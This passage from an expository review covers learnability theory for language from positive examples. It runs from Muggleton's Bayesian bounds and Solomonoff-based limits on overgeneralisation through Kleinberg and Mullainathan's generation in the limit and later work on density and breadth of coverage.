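The learner searches only about 0.61 × m hypotheses, starting with the most probable, and chooses the one with the highest posterior. If none of them fits, it guesses exactly the set of examples it has seen. A program can do this if it can check whether a case belongs to a hypothesis and estimate how general the hypothesis is.

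Muggleton tested such a program on a taxonomy of animals, illegal chess positions and a small English grammar, with up to 1,280 examples. Its average accuracy was always better than the bound guaranteed. For the animals and the grammar, the program needed fewer examples when all were positive than when some were negative, but for the chess positions it needed more.

The bound relies on assumptions that make learning easier. It is an average over targets drawn from the learner's own prior, in which the probability of the i-th hypothesis is proportional to 1/i². The first hypothesis is therefore correct 61% of the time, and one of the first ten is correct 94% of the time. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold if the prior doesn't match the actual distribution of targets. Muggleton considers the assumption that they match to be the more worrying one.

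The proof also assumes that no hypothesis covers more than half of the background distribution. This excludes "everything is allowed", the hypothesis that causes the most trouble when a learner has only positive examples. Muggleton considers the restriction mild because the complement of a large concept is small and could be learned instead, but that would require examples of what does not belong to the concept, which the learner does not have.

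### Learners that consider every program

Instead of choosing a list of grammars, a learner can consider every possible computer program. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) reviews what such a learner could achieve. The only assumption is that the speech comes from a process that a computer with a source of random numbers could run. This allows sentences to depend on one another and speakers to switch languages partway through.

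The learner gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits. This weight is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit, and it gives a simplicity prior over everything computable. The learner then predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average over all the programs. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error of these predictions is finite, however long the text goes on.

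In 2007, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi used Solomonoff's theorem to limit overgeneralisation. Before each word, the learner assigns some probability to words that would make the sentence ungrammatical. If K is the length of the shortest program that generates speech with the right probabilities, the expected total of these amounts over an endless text is at most:

K ÷ ln(2), or about 1.44 × K

The reason is similar to the argument for the excluded share e in nested hypotheses. When the learner puts a share e of its prediction on impossible words, the next word tends to raise the relative weight of the true program by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − e). That weight starts at 2^(−K) and cannot exceed 1, so the learner can make only a limited number of large mistakes.

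If K were a million bits, the total could not exceed 1.44 million, or an average of 1.44% per word over 100 million words. A similar theorem limits undergeneralisation. The expected number of times the learner underestimates the probability of the actual next word by a factor of ten or more is at most about 0.53 × K.

These limits apply to total error. An error with a rare verb adds little to the total, so a learner could keep making it for a very long time without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also guarantees only that the learner's predictions become as good as if it had identified the grammar, not that it ever does identify it.

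No real learner can make these predictions exactly. Some programs never finish, and no general method can tell which, so the average over all programs is uncomputable. Hsu and colleagues say it is an open question how closely a learner can approximate that average and how much of the guarantee would still hold. Hsu and Chater's comparison of two grammars for verbs such as "donate" is a smaller version that a computer can carry out, but it considers only the grammars somebody has written down.

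### A learner that a computer could run

Vitányi and Chater set out to prove a result for a computable learner, starting with a coin that has a fixed but unknown bias. The share of heads never stops fluctuating, so it isn't obvious that a learner could ever settle permanently on exactly 1/2.

A learner can eventually identify a coin's exact bias from its tosses if the possible biases form a list. After each toss, the learner picks the first bias on the list that is close enough to the observed share of heads, using a standard that gets stricter as tosses accumulate. The observed share eventually comes close enough to the true bias to rule out every earlier entry, and with a suitable standard the true bias itself is not ruled out.

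The same idea works for languages. Suppose sentences are drawn independently from a distribution that belongs to a list of computable distributions, and a program can write out that list. Then some algorithm settles on exactly the right distribution with probability 1. Since this distribution gives ungrammatical sentences a probability of zero, the learner also identifies the language. It could learn, for example, that English allows "I like to sing" but not "I enjoy to sing", a restriction that seems too arbitrary to follow from any inborn principle.

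The list can include every context-free grammar whose rule probabilities are rational numbers, but it cannot include all computable distributions. An earlier version of the work claimed a result for all of them, but other researchers proved this impossible.

Vitányi and Chater also prove a version for sentences that depend on one another. In this version, the learner settles on a process for which the observed text would be typical. Several processes may meet this condition, so the learner may not find the one that produced the text.

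In both versions the learner is an algorithm, unlike Solomonoff's predictor. But neither theorem establishes how many examples or how much time the learner needs, so it may be no more practical than Horning's search.

### Producing new sentences without identifying the language

A speaker may not need to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's adversary but had the learner produce a string after each example instead of guessing the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the true language and has not yet appeared among the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan called this generation in the limit and proved that it is possible for every list of infinite languages, including lists for which identification is impossible.

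In one of their examples, the candidates are evenly spaced sequences of integers. Some start at a particular number and go up forever, while others extend forever in both directions. An adversary can prevent identification by revealing a lower number each time the learner guesses where the sequence starts. But a learner who has seen 10 and 17 can safely produce 24, 31, 38 and so on, because every candidate that contains the first two numbers also contains these.

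This method fails if each candidate may also include any finite set of stray numbers. All the examples so far might then be strays, so no new number is certain to belong. The learner can still succeed by continuing the pattern of the two largest numbers seen. Once every stray has appeared, the largest numbers will soon come from the regular sequence, and from then on the learner will always be right, though it can never tell from the examples that it has reached that point.

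The general method has to deal with the subset problem. A learner who kept the first language on the list that fitted the examples would get stuck on any language that came before the true one and contained it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by using critical languages, which fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Each critical language therefore lies inside the previous one. After t examples, the learner looks at the first t languages and produces a new string from the last critical one among them.

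Suppose the list is "all whole numbers", "multiples of 3", "even numbers", "multiples of 10" and "multiples of 20", and the true language is "multiples of 10". The learner always produces the smallest number it can.

| Examples so far | Chain of critical languages | Learner produces |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 120, 180, 240, 300 | All numbers, multiples of 3 | 3, which is wrong |
| The same and 20 | All numbers, even numbers, multiples of 10, multiples of 20 | 40, which is valid |
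| The same and 10 | All numbers, even numbers, multiples of 10 | 30, which is valid |

The examples eventually contradict every language that comes before the true one on the list and leaves out part of it, as 20 contradicted "multiples of 3". After that, once the learner has reached the true language on the list, that language is always in the chain and contains every link further down. Everything in the last link is therefore in the true language, even though the learner can't tell which link the true language is.

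Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that a program can do this if it can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The program compares two languages on only finitely many strings and gradually increases that number, so it never has to decide whether one infinite language lies inside another, which is undecidable.

Producing valid strings is easier than judging whether a given string is valid. At the second row of the table, the learner cannot tell whether 30 belongs to the language, but every string it produces from then on will be valid.

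### How much of the language the learner can cover

A generator can meet this standard while using very little of the language. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an English generator that only produces sentences calling itself good, adding one more "very" each time. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method tends towards such narrow output because it may keep moving to smaller languages. They asked whether avoiding invalid strings requires giving up breadth.

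*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) found that a large family of generators can't combine validity with full breadth, meaning coverage of the entire language, on collections of languages that no learner can identify.

Later work measures partial coverage by ranking the strings of the true language by importance and finding the share of the first n that the generator produced before the adversary showed them. The lower density is the highest level that this share eventually stays above, or arbitrarily close to, as n grows. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that the lower density can be zero for the original method.

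Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei first found a method that guarantees a lower density of 1/8, and then one that guarantees 1/2. No deterministic method that produces one string per example can do better, because even if the generator knows the language, the adversary can always show the most important string that neither side has used yet, and so claim half of the strings. A generator that produces nine strings per example can raise the guarantee to 9/10.

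Cai and colleagues reached 1/2 with a simpler change to the original method. The original loses coverage when an example falls outside its current guess, because the generator could not have produced that string. Their version searches further down the list only after its guess has stayed the same for a long time, and the required wait doubles at each stage. Such losses among the first n strings then grow only in proportion to log n, so their share shrinks to zero. If the adversary must fix the order of the examples in advance, a generator that makes random choices can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

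A generator can cover a high share of a language overall and still leave large gaps, such as a topic it never mentions. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore require good coverage in every sufficiently large region. In the simplest case, the strings lie along a line and a region is a stretch of that line. The best coverage that can be guaranteed under this requirement depends on the collection of languages, and for some languages it is zero.

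This is because, in a nested chain, some strings become safe to produce only after an example has ruled out a smaller language, so a region may divide into layers that become safe one after another. The adversary can take the first string in each layer, and the two sides then take turns. If 99 strings form a single layer, the generator can get 49. If they form 33 layers of three, it gets 33, and if each string is its own layer, it gets none.

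In one dimension, a single generator can achieve the best possible guarantee for every language in the collection at once. Kleinberg and Wei prove that this can be impossible in two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent text. A generator may have to cover one possible language less well to cover another as well as possible, so its designer has to decide which languages matter most.
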